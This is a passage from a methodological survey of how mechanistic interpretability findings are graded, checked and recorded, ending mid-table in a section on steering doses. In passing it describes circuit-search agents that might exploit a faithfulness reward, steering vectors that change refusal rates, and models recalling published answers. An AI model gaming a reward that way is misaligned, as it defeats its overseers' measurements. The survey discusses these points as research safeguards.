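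| Intervention | Replaces activations and measures how often the model refuses | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | Takes one prompt that got past the model's refusal and finds the change that would have prevented this | For this prompt, the change would have caused refusal | The same change works on other prompts |

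Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues call making such a claim a rung mismatch, and in a pilot study they coded 186 published claims for it. They distinguish it from an identification gap, where the evidence is on the right rung but fits several explanations. For instance, patching may show that one set of components can change a behaviour, but other sets could change it too.

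The rungs are easier to apply than the Mechanistic Validity grades and rest on an established theory of causation, but they are much coarser. A single ablation and a circuit confirmed by years of patching experiments both fall on the intervention rung. A finding's rung also doesn't depend on baselines, sample size or replication, so the IIA of 80% on random networks counts as interventional evidence too.

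The two schemes differ on what an ablation proves. Mechanistic Validity accepts a well-controlled ablation as evidence that a component is necessary, which is enough for its second grade. Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as the counterfactual claim that the output for a particular input would have been different without the component. An average over many prompts can't establish that, because the ablation may have a large effect on some prompts and none on others.

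Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about activations, because a researcher can run the same prompt twice and change one activation the second time. The difficulty is linking that change to a concept. The second run shows what the model would have done with different values at that layer, which may not be what it would have done had it represented the request as harmful. Joshi and colleagues leave open when activation patching amounts to a counterfactual.

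### Pass/fail gates

A gate replaces the scale with a minimum standard. Reblitz-Richardson's validity gate works this way, since it rejects a token position before anyone interprets the scores measured there. *MechRL* (2026) applies gates to finished circuits. It describes agents that search for circuits and earn a reward for faithful ones, so an agent might find a circuit that exploits the reward without capturing the mechanism. To guard against this, the paper sets three conditions:

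1. The circuit contains the components that earlier human analysis identified, where such an analysis exists.
2. Ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour.
3. A random circuit with the same number of connections is not faithful.

The third condition is a null baseline, so it bears directly on whether the faithfulness score is an artefact. The first condition is weaker than it looks, because Miller and colleagues showed how much a published circuit's score can depend on the ablation method, and a new method that recovers the same components may have inherited the same problem.

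*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) describes a gate for the claim that a circuit analysis leads to. The study covered 7,561 defensible ways of analysing one model's behaviour on one task, and sorted the results by the circuit's size and its position in the model. The most common claim, a widely distributed circuit in the early layers, came from 41.1% of the analyses. The runner-up, at 28.5%, was a sparse circuit in the late layers. The probability that two analyses drawn at random lead to different claims is

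1 − (sum of the squared shares) = 1 − (0.411² + 0.285² + …) = 0.73

The study set a threshold of 0.20 in advance. Passing it required at least 80% of the analyses to make the same claim, even under the most lenient of three standards. Merging the size classes did not bring agreement to that level, because the analyses still split into 47.9% for early layers, 43.6% for late layers and 8.5% for middle layers.

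Despite the failure at such a gate, some of the 7,561 results may not be artefacts. But a researcher who ran only one of the analyses could not tell whether the location came from the model or from the analysis.

Gates work better for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to use a token position, than for evidence that comes in degrees. In 2024, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied formal tests to six published circuits. It found that circuits built into a model by hand matched the ideal, while circuits discovered in trained transformers met the criteria "to varying degrees".

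### GRADE, and schemes that come close to grading artefacts

Medicine has a well-established scale called GRADE, which dates from 2004. Reviewers use it to rate the certainty of evidence for a treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for reasons such as a risk of bias, conflicting results between studies, patients who differ from those in question, wide confidence intervals, or signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. They can also raise it, for example when the effect is very large.

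Mechanistic Validity names GRADE as one of its models, but in GRADE the type of study only determines the starting rating. Badly flawed trials can fall to "very low", below sound observational evidence that stays at "low". A similar scheme for interpretability would start an IIA result high and lower it sharply if untrained networks scored just as high, while a probe result would start low but fall no further if the controls revealed no problems. That would bring the two questions closer together, although GRADE also combines them into one rating.

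Reviewers usually apply GRADE to a body of studies, so they can check whether the results are consistent. Many interpretability findings rest on a single study of a single model, so there is often nothing to compare.

No scheme seems to grade the likelihood of an artefact directly. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* comes close with a procedure that offers "quantifiable confidence". The researcher derives a prediction, tests it blind on models not used before, intervenes with controls and at several strengths, and checks whether the result holds on unfamiliar data. Passing every step makes an artefact less likely, but the confidence applies to the mechanism as a whole.

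In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) sketch letter grades from A to E for whether a circuit contains unnecessary parts. Their system would combine the available evidence into a score between 0 and 1, with cut-offs such as 0.95 and 0.90. They also suggest tracking the assumptions behind each claim, so that a claim automatically becomes doubtful when one of its assumptions fails. The proposal is an illustration, and they advise against trusting any audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice.

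Grading how likely a finding is to be an artefact requires knowing how often both artefacts and genuine findings pass the tests used. Few studies measure these rates, so a grade of "10% likely to be an artefact" would usually be a guess. For now, it is more honest to record the tests and their results.

### Two findings on each scale

Suppose a probe on layer 8 of a model distinguishes singular from plural subjects with 90% accuracy, but nobody has run a control task, an untrained baseline or an intervention. Suppose also that two methods have found largely the same circuit for a task in one model.

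| Scale | Probe with 90% accuracy and no controls | Circuit found by two methods in one model |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of an artefact | Unknown | Lower for the shared components, depending on how independent the methods are |
| Mechanistic Validity grade | Proposed | Causally suggestive, if the other requirements for that grade are met |
| Mechanistic Validity tag | Representational as a claim, but without the minimum evidence | Causal-mechanistic if the circuit is necessary and sufficient; not transportable |
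| Pearl's rung | Association | Intervention, if at least one method changes activations |
| Gate based on a null baseline | Not run | Passed only if random circuits of the same size scored lower |

*Verdicts* uses a nearly identical probe as its example of a Proposed claim. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of probing, an intervention along the probe's direction could raise the claim to Causally suggestive, and control tasks and agreement with other methods could then raise it to Mechanistically supported. A control task alone would leave it at Proposed, although that is the test most likely to reveal whether the 90% is an artefact. A carefully controlled probe therefore receives the same grade as an uncontrolled one, which is the main practical reason to record artefact tests separately.

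Two methods agree on the circuit, but Mechanistic Validity assigns the triangulation grade only if the methods have different weaknesses. Using activation patching with two different settings does not meet this condition, but combining patching with an analysis of the weights might. The circuit must also meet every requirement for the lower grades.

The "Mary and John" circuit shows how strict this is. The site calls it the most thoroughly analysed circuit in the field but grades it Causally suggestive, "approaching Mechanistically supported". Nobody had systematically tested whether ablating it harms other tasks too, and the 87% has no confidence interval. Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* gives an overlap of 0.61 between the heads found by patching and those found from the weights:

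overlap = heads in both circuits ÷ heads in either circuit

If both circuits had 26 heads, they would share about 20. The figure is best treated as an illustration, because the site's case study calls it an estimate and says nobody has reported a systematic comparison.

The grade also depends on which page a reader consults. *Verdict Anatomy* has a lower bar than *Verdicts* for the grade "Mechanistically supported". It requires ablation and patching, at least two kinds of ablation, and only partial evidence that the effect is specific. A circuit confirmed by ablation and patching could therefore get that grade under *Verdict Anatomy* but not under *Verdicts*.

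Even if the two methods share no faults, their agreement does not show that the circuit is the only one. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) separates the claim that some circuit of a given size is sufficient from the claim that no smaller circuit is. One working example proves the first claim, but the second requires evidence against every smaller circuit, and GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads alone can form more than 10²⁷ sets of fewer than 26 heads. Agreement between two methods therefore supports calling the result "a circuit for this task", but not "the smallest circuit" or "the circuit".

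### What a grade leaves out

An ordered grade doesn't show which test a finding failed. Mechanistic Validity grades both the "Mary and John" circuit and ROME, a method for editing facts, as "Causally suggestive". The circuit needs to be tested on other tasks. ROME's edits also work in layers that supposedly do not store the fact, and more editing experiments of the same kind would not solve that problem.

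The site anticipates this objection. It requires a full verdict to include the grade, the strongest evidence, the weakest evidence, the experiment needed for the next grade, and the model and task to which the claim applies. The verdict must also list the areas that nobody has examined, to prevent what the site calls "silent upgrading by selective citation". This answers the objection only if people who cite the finding include the whole verdict, and they are likely to copy the grade and drop the rest.

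Thresholds, such as a reliability of 0.7 for "Mechanistically supported" or a minimality of 0.95 for an A grade, are also conventions rather than mathematical results. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds in their evaluation framework may lack a theoretical basis and need calibration against data. Lan and colleagues accept that no single cut-off can define when steering works "well", and would instead require tests on realistic tasks.

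The exact choice of a conventional threshold matters little when a result is far from it. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, the most common claim had a share of 41.1% and would have failed at 80%, 90% or 95%. When a result is close to the threshold, its grade depends on that choice and takes much more evidence to justify. *Same behavior, different mechanism* calculates that the number of trials needed to establish a circuit claim grows with the inverse square of the score's distance from the threshold. A score 0.02 above the threshold therefore needs about 25 times as many trials as one 0.10 above it. Reporting the score and its interval next to the grade lets readers apply a different threshold.

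The most serious fault is to give "not tested" and "tested and failed" the same label. Lan and colleagues built a small tool in which a language model checks a description of a circuit against ten guidelines, with instructions to mark a guideline as false if the evidence is "missing or unclear". In their example, a simplified account of the "Mary and John" circuit, the tool gives eight ticks and two crosses. One cross is for stability across random seeds, which the account does not discuss. The circuit would get the same cross if someone had tested it on other seeds and it had failed.

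Mechanistic Validity's grades also don't distinguish a missing test from a failed one. The "Mary and John" circuit is graded Causally suggestive partly because nobody has tested whether its effect is specific to the task. According to *Verdict Tier 3*, a better-supported circuit drops to the same grade if it fails that test. The site's case studies separate "Not tested" from "Weak" for each criterion, but "Weak" covers both inadequate evidence and evidence against the claim.

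*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes a neuroimaging platform that assigns each claim one of six states: accepted, qualified, revised, blocked, rejected or deferred. A claim that still needs evidence can be labelled deferred rather than rejected.

For interpretability, four outcomes per test would be enough: passed, failed, inconclusive and not run. "Inconclusive" would cover cases such as Reblitz-Richardson's projections onto moral directions, where the test could not distinguish even the positive control from random directions. The probe above would be labelled "subject number decodable at layer 8; association only; control task not run; untrained baseline not run". If someone later runs the control task and the probe scores 88% on it, that entry changes to "failed", but the claim stays on the same level of Pearl's ladder.

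## Recording what confirmed or overturned a finding

When a control task's status changes from "not run" to "failed", readers also need to know who ran it, on which data and with whose code. "Confirmed" needs the same details because it can mean that the author reran the script, that a second method gave a similar result, or that another team repeated the work on another model.

One entry in Reblitz-Richardson's log of changes is headed "Replicated and pooled". The original experiment used 23 pairs of prompts to measure how much of a patch's effect on refusal remains when the patch is restricted to a few directions. The replication added 19 pairs. Rerunning the old pairs reproduced the original result. The new pairs alone were inconclusive, though their result was in the same direction, and the main figure now comes from all 42 pairs. A reader who saw only "replicated" would probably assume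 that the new pairs had confirmed the result by themselves.

### What a check shares with the original

A check that uses the same data, code, method or people as the original study is a poor test of whatever the two share, because a fault there can affect both results. The table shows typical cases, starting with those that share the most.

| Confirmation source | Data | Code | Method | People | Fault it could reveal |
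|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun by the author | Same | Same | Same | Same | Random variation between runs |
| Fresh reading by the author | Same | Same | Same | Same | Errors in reasoning or wording |
| Outside rerun of the original code | Same | Same | Same | New | Missing steps and unstated settings |
| Same instrument on another model | New | Same | Same | Same | A peculiarity of the first model |
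| Second method, same team | Same | New | New | Same | A fault in the first method |
| Behavioural test, same team | New | New | New | Same | A wrong prediction about what the model does |
| Outside study with its own materials | New | New | New | New | Most of the above, except assumptions that both teams make |

The order is approximate because the best check depends on the suspected fault. An outside rerun is more useful than a second method if a published script seems to omit a step, but if the baseline is wrong, the rerun will reproduce the error.

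Lan and colleagues give an invented example in which a repeat succeeds but the finding is wrong. Auditors examine a study of a model that reads patients' descriptions and flags signs of a heart attack. They repeat the main experiment with new random seeds and equivalent prompts, and find effects of about the same size. But the study had measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors use the logit difference between "urgent" and "non urgent" instead, several components that had looked important have a negligible or negative effect. Repeating the experiment could not reveal this because the repeat used the same measure as the study.

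Lan and colleagues call an exact repeat a replication and a repeat under varied conditions a reproduction. Some other fields swap the two terms, so recording what changed is safer.

Independence matters most when a check agrees with the original result. As the odds calculation for dependent tests showed, passing a second test adds no evidence if it has the same fault as the first. But if authors find a mistake in their own code, the discovery counts even though their check isn't independent of the original study.

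### When agreement between methods means something

Two methods may find the same circuit because they share a bias. For example, both might favour attention heads with large outputs, whatever the task. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to detect shared bias among several kinds of test for psychological traits. The same reasoning applies to circuits found by several methods.

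The researcher applies every method to every circuit and compares the results in pairs. Results from different methods on the same circuit should agree more than results from the same method on different circuits. Results from different methods on different circuits should agree least.

Suppose a researcher uses activation patching and an analysis of the weights to find two circuits in GPT-2 small, one for completing names and one for comparing years. This gives four lists, and each contains 20 heads. The researcher compares them with the overlap measure used earlier, so two lists that share 15 heads have an overlap of 15 ÷ (20 + 20 − 15) = 0.60. All the numbers here are invented:

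| Lists compared | Passing case: shared heads (overlap) | Failing case: shared heads (overlap) |
|---|---|---|
| Same circuit, different methods | 15 (0.60) | 15 (0.60) |
| Different circuits, same method | 8 (0.25) | 17 (0.74) |
| Different circuits, different methods | 4 (0.11) | 13 (0.48) |

In the passing case, the lists depend mainly on the task. Two random lists of 20 heads from GPT-2 small's 144 would share about 2.8 heads, an overlap of 0.07, so 0.11 is close to chance. In the failing case, patching returns 17 of the same 20 heads for both the name task and the year task. A researcher who studied only the name circuit would have reported an agreement of 0.60 in both cases and could not have told them apart.

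Even sound methods will fail this test if the two tasks really do use the same heads, so the researcher should choose several tasks that are expected to have little in common. The matrix can also miss a fault that affects only one circuit. If both methods use the same badly designed prompts for the name task, they may agree on the wrong heads for that task. Those heads may still differ from the ones found for other tasks, so the result looks like a pass.

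### A finding that several checks had supported

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, June 2026) reported a pattern that further experiments supported but that later proved to be largely an artefact. The paper examined 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps of the language model OLMo-2 1B. By step 4,000, a probe for moral content averaged about 95% accuracy, and it improved little after that.

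To detect later changes, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations at levels of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. Each layer's score, called the critical noise, was the lowest level at which the probe's accuracy fell below 60%, or 10 if it never did. A high score meant that the layer held the information robustly.

Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the critical noise of early layers fell from 10.0 to 1.8, while late layers stayed at the maximum. The paper concluded that training makes late layers more robust than early ones. It reported the same pattern in the larger OLMo-3 7B and, across four random splits of the data, with a second set of sentences whose moral meaning depends on context.

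Noise of a fixed size disturbs large activations less than small ones. If one layer's activations are ten times as large as another's and otherwise identical, its probe will withstand ten times as much noise. Reblitz-Richardson later corrected for this using the root mean square of the activations, a measure of their typical size. The ratio of late to early critical noise then fell from between 7 and 15 to about 2. This implies late activations were roughly four to eight times as large as early ones.

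The expected ordering failed at 8 of the 37 checkpoints after the correction. Reblitz-Richardson also withdrew a reported decline in critical noise from 18.3 to 4.7 over training, because the corrected values hardly changed (13.8 to 15.0). He does not claim the remaining factor of 2 as a real difference, since the correction accounts for activation size but not for how the activations' variance is spread across directions.

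The experiments with the larger model, the second set of sentences and the four splits showed that the pattern was repeatable. They could not reveal the fault, because they all added noise without correcting for activation size.

Reblitz-Richardson credits the discovery to a fresh reading of the records after publication, not to the programme's written protocol for checking instruments. Earlier working sessions had gone over the same result many times without noticing the problem. He adds that the case does not show whether the protocol would have caught the error in advance. It is unclear who did the fresh reading. It may have been a new session of an AI agent, since he describes the reading as "cold-boot" and "fresh-context" and discloses extensive use of Anthropic's Claude. A record should include who did the reading, because a person who returns to their own work and a model that starts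 without the earlier conversation may miss different things.

The correction may also be needed within a single layer. Reblitz-Richardson considers uncorrected scores valid there because the activations have the same scale. But the decline that disappeared after correction suggests that their scale changed during training, so comparing a layer's uncorrected scores at two stages of training can also mislead. The June paper made a similar comparison between fine-tuned versions of the model. Training on statements such as "Stealing is wrong" left 10 of 16 layers fragile, compared with 6 or 7 after training on natural text. Fine-tuning can also change the size of activations, so this result needs the same check.

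### The claim ledger

Reblitz-Richardson's research programme used a claim ledger, which links every number in the programme to a row with the sentence it belongs to. A draft containing a number with no row counts as wrong until someone adds the row.

The ledger also has a register of superseded claims that lists each withdrawn claim with its replacement, so that people don't copy an old result from an earlier draft. Two entries come from the six instrument failures described earlier: the sum of 3.05, replaced by 0.9999, and Llama's asymmetry score of 0.82, replaced by −0.28.

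Another entry in the register covers the experiment on restricted patches. With 11 pairs of prompts, the headline was that refusal depends on features outside the moral subspace. With 23 pairs, Reblitz-Richardson replaced it with the weaker claim that patching only the moral subspace changes refusal less than patching everything does. His description of the register stops at the weaker claim, but a later experiment superseded that too, so someone who looked up the original headline would find an outdated replacement. Each entry should link to the current claim, or the replacement should have its own entry that links to the next one.

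A separate set of flags marks numbers on which documents still disagree. A flagged number is not printed, but the general conclusion stands if its direction is not in doubt. Each number's row should include the settings used to compute it, because they can change the value. For example, the participation ratio of GPT-OSS is 9.4 for the raw activations and 12.8 after standardization, and one of Reblitz-Richardson's charts shows the 12.8 next to raw values for the other three models.

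To keep copies of a number consistent, the programme publishes a list of each number's origin and content hash, a short code that changes when the underlying file changes. A script then checks that the copies used for charts match the originals.

A row also needs to state how much of a finding a check covered. In an earlier experiment, Reblitz-Richardson steered two models along a direction for harmfulness, which switched 23% of Llama's replies and 33% of a Qwen model's replies between compliance and refusal. A later control on Llama compared this direction with 20 random directions of the same length. The harmfulness direction switched no replies, while the 95th percentile for random directions was 61% of replies at one steering strength and 83% at another. Nobody repeated the test on the Qwen model, so the record should mark the Llama result as overturned and the Qwen result as untested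 against random directions.

A ledger makes mistakes in the text around a number easier to find, but somebody still has to compare the sentences with the numbers. In describing the June error, for example, Reblitz-Richardson writes that the paper had reported late layers as "far more fragile", although their higher critical noise means they were more robust. He illustrates the ratio of between 7 and 15 with the values 10.0 and 1.8, whose ratio is only 5.6. The value of 18.3 is higher than the published method's maximum of 10, so it must come from a different calculation.

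### Which claims depend on which

Withdrawing one claim may undermine others across several papers. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers map how claims depend on each other. A user enters a claim and links it to the sentence, plot or other claim it depends on, whereas a citation usually points to a whole paper. Other users can add reasons, mark a link as weak or strong, and keep asking what each reason depends on until they reach assumptions that everyone in the discussion accepts.

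When an assumption fails, the software marks the claims that depend on it as doubtful and alerts the people who follow those claims. Researchers who disagree about what a claim depends on can edit their own copy of the map.

The June paper shows how this could help. Its results on depth in OLMo-2 1B, in OLMo-3 7B and on the second set of sentences all assume that a given amount of noise disturbs every layer equally. Once that assumption failed, all three results would be in doubt, even if only the one for OLMo-2 1B had been retested. The paper also reported that probes for single moral words became accurate at about step 1,000, and probes for moral meaning in context at about step 5,000. Those results used no noise, so their status would not change.

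Lan and colleagues begin with a case where the original labels would have been misleading. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) studied how small neural networks learn the operations of mathematical groups, such as combining two rotations. Both papers passed peer review, but they reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism. A third study, by Wilson Wu and colleagues, found that both explanations were partly correct and that differences in method had prevented a direct comparison. Labeling either paper "confirmed" or "refuted" would therefore be wrong. The record has to state which part of each explanation was correct and cite the third study as the source.

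Useful checks can also appear outside papers. According to Lan and colleagues, a researcher retested the "Mary and John" circuit with another method, causal scrubbing, and recovered only fractions of the original logit difference. This result is in a comment on the forum LessWrong. A record should be able to cite such a comment and include a copy in case the original disappears.

No dependency map can be complete, and Lan and colleagues do not expect one to replace written arguments. They suggest that researchers or language models could give each claim a validity score, which would change automatically with the scores of the claims it depends on. These scores could look more exact than the judgements behind them. If a claim has other support, a failed assumption should not count as a refutation. The platform needs active users, and its proposers have yet to recruit them.

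### Agreement with published explanations

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, investigated how much agreement between an automated system's explanation and a published one supports both. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits, and it designed experiments to work out what each component does. GPT-5 then judged which of the human researchers' explanations each of the agent's matched.

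The agent appeared competitive with the human analyses after 6,382 tool calls. But Claude did about as well when it was given a fixed set of experimental results and could not run more experiments. The score compares only the final explanations, so it doesn't measure the quality of the experiments.

Some of the published explanations are also questionable. An earlier study described attention head 2.6 of the language model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", which attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that rejected the published description would have lost marks, even though its conclusion was reasonable.

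Agreement is less independent than it looks, because the models may have seen the answer during training. When asked about the "Mary and John" circuit without running any experiments, Claude listed the heads and their functions. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recalling the published work. Such recall is easy to overlook because, during the experiments, Claude did not mention that it recognised the task, usually avoided the original terminology and still made mistakes.

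To test how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the real experimental results with randomly shuffled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Performance fell substantially only when α was above 0.7. The agent must therefore have used the experimental results, because the shuffling would not have affected memory. Its good performance at lower values could come from memory or from patterns still recognisable in the mixture.

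Another measure needs no published explanation. If two attention heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. Each grouping of heads gets a score between −1 and 1, which is higher when heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. For the "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average.

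On four of five circuits, groupings with higher scores tended to be closer to the published ones, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.74. On Pythia-160M, where the description of head 2.6 is doubtful, the correlation was only 0.03. The measure tests whether heads belong together, so a group would get the same score whether its description was right or completely wrong.

An AI system that may have seen the original paper in training is more like a reader of that paper than an outside replicator. The record should name the model and state whether the model could give the answer without running any experiments.

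### Peer review

Barez and colleagues colour the citations in their survey by publication status, using orange for books and peer-reviewed papers and green for preprints, technical reports, workshop papers and blog posts. They warn that works cited in green are not necessarily less reliable, and advise readers to check whether a work's status has changed.

Reviewers mainly judge the written account, so orange does not guarantee that anyone has repeated the experiments. The two contradictory papers on group operations would both be orange. So would Lan and colleagues' proposal, published in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, although nobody has yet tested the platform it describes. Publication status is worth recording, with a date, but it should not change the result of any artefact test.

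### Behavioural experiments

A behavioural experiment changes a model's input and measures what the model does, without reading its activations, so it can't repeat a fault in a probe or SAE. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a pipeline that automates such experiments and was developed in a research programme at Anthropic.

CHIVE first collects 30 responses to each prompt and has a language model look for unexpected behaviour. An agent then investigates each behaviour in 5 to 15 experiments. In each experiment, it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. In one case, Google's model Gemma made a coding error, and the agent attributed the error to misleading parameter names. If this explanation is correct,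 the error should disappear when the parameters are renamed.

Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results as labels. They do not assume the written explanations are true, because a compelling explanation may leave out details or be partly wrong. Records should likewise list the measured result, such as "renaming the parameters reduced the error", with both error rates, separately from any explanation of why it happened.

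Small effects can go unnoticed with 30 responses per prompt. If a behaviour occurs about half the time, the standard error of the difference between two prompts is about 13 percentage points, so the minimum detectable effect is about 36 points.

Karvonen and colleagues then used the results to test three kinds of tool that read activations: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder and an SAE. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. It always saw the transcript, and in some conditions it could also consult one of the tools up to five times. No tool improved its predictions. The tools' output usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal connection between them. The output sometimes helped, as with the parameter names, but in other cases it missed the relevant information or was misleading, which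 offset the gains.

When a tool's output agrees with an explanation, the record should state whether the person or model interpreting it had already seen the transcript. If so, the agreement may add little. Karvonen and colleagues note that most case studies in system cards, the safety documents developers publish with their models, lack a comparison based on the transcript alone. They consider causal claims from these tools only suggestive for now. However, most behaviours in their test were fairly simple, and system cards often use the tools to investigate what a model believed, which editing a prompt cannot measure directly.

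A behavioural experiment also does not show where in the network an effect arises. Renaming the parameters can show that the names caused Gemma's error, but not that a particular layer or SAE feature was responsible. Confirming that part of the finding requires intervening on the activations.

### A sample record

The record below combines fields suggested by these sources. It is not a published standard, and nobody has tested it. The entry is for the June 2026 finding about layer depth.

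| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In OLMo-2 1B, late layers hold moral content more robustly than early layers |
| Type of evidence | Association; a probe on saved activations |
| Instrument | Linear probe with random noise at five levels from 0.1 to 10; 60% accuracy threshold; noise not adjusted for activation size |
| Original result | Critical noise 7 to 15 times as high in late layers as in early ones |
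| Publication status | Preprint, 9 June 2026 |
| Supporting checks | OLMo-3 7B: new model, same method and author. Second set of sentences, four splits: new data, same model, method and author |
| Artefact tests | Activation size: failed. Spread of variance across directions: not run |
| Overturned by | Fresh reading of the claim ledger after publication, followed by a correction for activation size; reader not identified |
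| Shared with the original | Model, research programme and most of the method |
| Current label | Largely an artefact of activation size |
| Replacement | Ratio of about 2, not claimed as a real difference |
| Numbers to check | The example of 10.0 and 1.8 gives 5.6, not 7 to 15; the value 18.3 exceeds the published maximum of 10 |
| Claims to recheck | Depth pattern in OLMo-3 7B and on the second set of sentences; comparison of fine-tuned models |
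| Claims not affected | Order in which the probes became accurate during training |
| Most useful next check | An outside team repeats the measurement with its own code and noise scaled to each layer |

The full fifteen-field record is worth the effort for findings that appear in a paper's abstract or that other claims depend on. For other findings, one row with the number, its source, its label and any replacement is enough.

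## Using the labels in counts and averages

Suppose a review covers ten measurements of the same effect. Seven have passed their artefact tests and score 0.50 each. The other three come from an instrument with a suspected fault and score 0.90 each. (All the scores are invented.) The reviewer can treat the three suspect results in four ways:

| Treatment | Average | Bias it can introduce |
|---|---|---|
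| Include them | 0.62 | Any artefact counts in full |
| Exclude them | 0.50 | Genuine results disappear, perhaps mostly high or mostly low ones |
| Give each a weight of 0.3 | 0.55 | Part of any artefact remains, and the size of that part depends on a weight somebody chose |
| Report with and without | 0.62 and 0.50 | None in the figures themselves, but people may quote only the one they prefer |

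If a fault adds 0.40 to each of the three scores, the average should be 0.50, and including them overstates it by 0.12. If the instrument works, the average should be 0.62, and excluding them understates it by 0.12. One instrument produced all three scores, so they are probably all sound or all faulty, and the weighted average of 0.55 is wrong in both cases.

Excluding results labeled spurious can distort an average even when every remaining result is sound. If the test rejects high results more often than low ones, or the reverse, the remaining results are unrepresentative.

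Quarantining a suspect result means reporting its value and the reason for suspicion, but leaving it out of all totals and not using it to support any general claim.

### Steering doses in chat and in agents

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) measures whether the same dose of a steering vector has the same effect in ordinary chat as it does when the model works as an agent, calling software tools and reading the results over several turns. The dose is the multiple of the vector that the researcher adds to the residual stream. Researchers usually calibrate the vector in chat, but many models now work as agents. Pinto quarantined two of the study's eight measurements.

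Each of the eight cells combines one model with one task, which is either to raise or to lower the model's refusal rate. Pinto ran 200 prompts per cell at a series of doses, in chat and in an agent format, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the responses in each setting. The curve's midpoint is the dose that produces half of the full effect. The result for a cell is

shift = midpoint in the agent − midpoint in chat

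so a negative shift means that the agent needs a lower dose.

A July 2026 paper by Pinto used a simpler measure, the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat at a single dose. Models with a ratio above 1 were "amplifiers" and those below 1 were "attenuators". In all five cells where the new study could check this, the ratio was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. For Llama it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. A count of amplifiers would therefore depend on which doses were chosen.

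The midpoints can also be unreliable, because at very high doses a model's output breaks down and a difference between chat and agent may then have nothing to do with the chosen direction. Pinto therefore also steered each model with at least five random directions of the same length. At every dose, Pinto calculated the gap between the success rates in chat and in the agent under the real direction, then subtracted the median gap under the random ones. The ceiling is the first dose after this difference peaks at which it is zero or below. A cell is GREEN if both of its midpoints are below the ceiling and RED if either is not.

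| Model and task | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in agent | Shift (95% interval) | Agent ÷ chat | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, raise | 4.8 | 5.9 | +1.013 (0.777 to 1.273) | 1.21 | GREEN |
| OLMo-2-7B, lower | 17.9 | 12.4 | −5.497 (−7.851 to −3.175) | 0.69 | GREEN |
| Qwen2.5-7B, lower | 17.0 | 6.2 | −10.855 (−15.814 to −4.614) | 0.36 | GREEN |
| Qwen2.5-7B, raise | 33.0 | 20.6 | −12.368 (−13.726 to −10.876) | 0.63 | GREEN |
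| Gemma-3-12B, raise | 2,319.8 | 1,433.7 | −886.066 (−945.445 to −806.491) | 0.62 | GREEN |
| Qwen2.5-3B, raise | 17.8 | 17.5 | −0.237 (−1.303 to 0.818) | 0.99 | GREEN |
| OLMo-2-7B, raise | 16.7 | 37.1 | +20.419 (18.863 to 21.769) | 2.22 | RED |
| Starling-7B, lower | 7.3 | 6.9 | −0.365 (−1.206 to 0.488) | 0.95 | RED |

GREEN covers two situations that should have separate labels. For Gemma, Qwen2.5-3B and the "raise" task on Qwen2.5-7B, the difference never fell back to zero at any dose tested, so those cells have no ceiling for their midpoints to exceed. The other three GREEN cells do have a ceiling, and their midpoints did not exceed it.

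### The largest positive shift

The shift of +20.419 on OLMo-2-7B is the largest positive one in the study, but its narrow interval reflects only random error. In the agent, the response rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30 and fell to about zero at 43, because by then the output had collapsed. Only 23% of the agent's answers were coherent at 30, and 1% at 43. The fitted curve descends instead of rising, so its midpoint of 37.1 marks the dose at which the effect disappeared. Pinto ran no doses between 30 and 43.

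Weighting made this worse because the least reliable point got the greatest weight in the fit. At a dose of 43, two of the agent's 200 answers were still coherent, too few for the program to calculate an uncertainty, so it replaced the missing value with the smallest uncertainty it allowed.

A second summary of the same cell, calculated without fitting a curve from the dose at which the measured response crosses one half, gives a shift of −3.556. Pinto also analysed each cell in 56 ways, varying choices such as the type of curve and the range of doses. In every GREEN cell, at least 93% of these analyses agreed on the sign of the shift, compared with 25% in this cell.

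Pinto does not replace +20.419 with −3.556, because the data do not identify any shift for this cell. The quarantine applies only to this task, so the other OLMo cell, where the model's refusal rate goes down, stays in the count.

The two summaries differ in sign in both RED cells and in none of the six GREEN ones. Two cells chosen at random from the eight would be the RED ones 1 time in 28, so this pattern mildly supports the rule. However, Pinto made the comparison after the labels were known and does not treat 2 of 2 and 0 of 6 as error rates.

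### Counting models instead of cells

With every cell included, two of eight shifts are positive. Without the RED cells, one of six is. This count treats −0.237 as a negative shift although its interval extends well above zero, so it is better to count unclear results separately:

| What is counted | Clearly positive | Clearly negative | Unclear |
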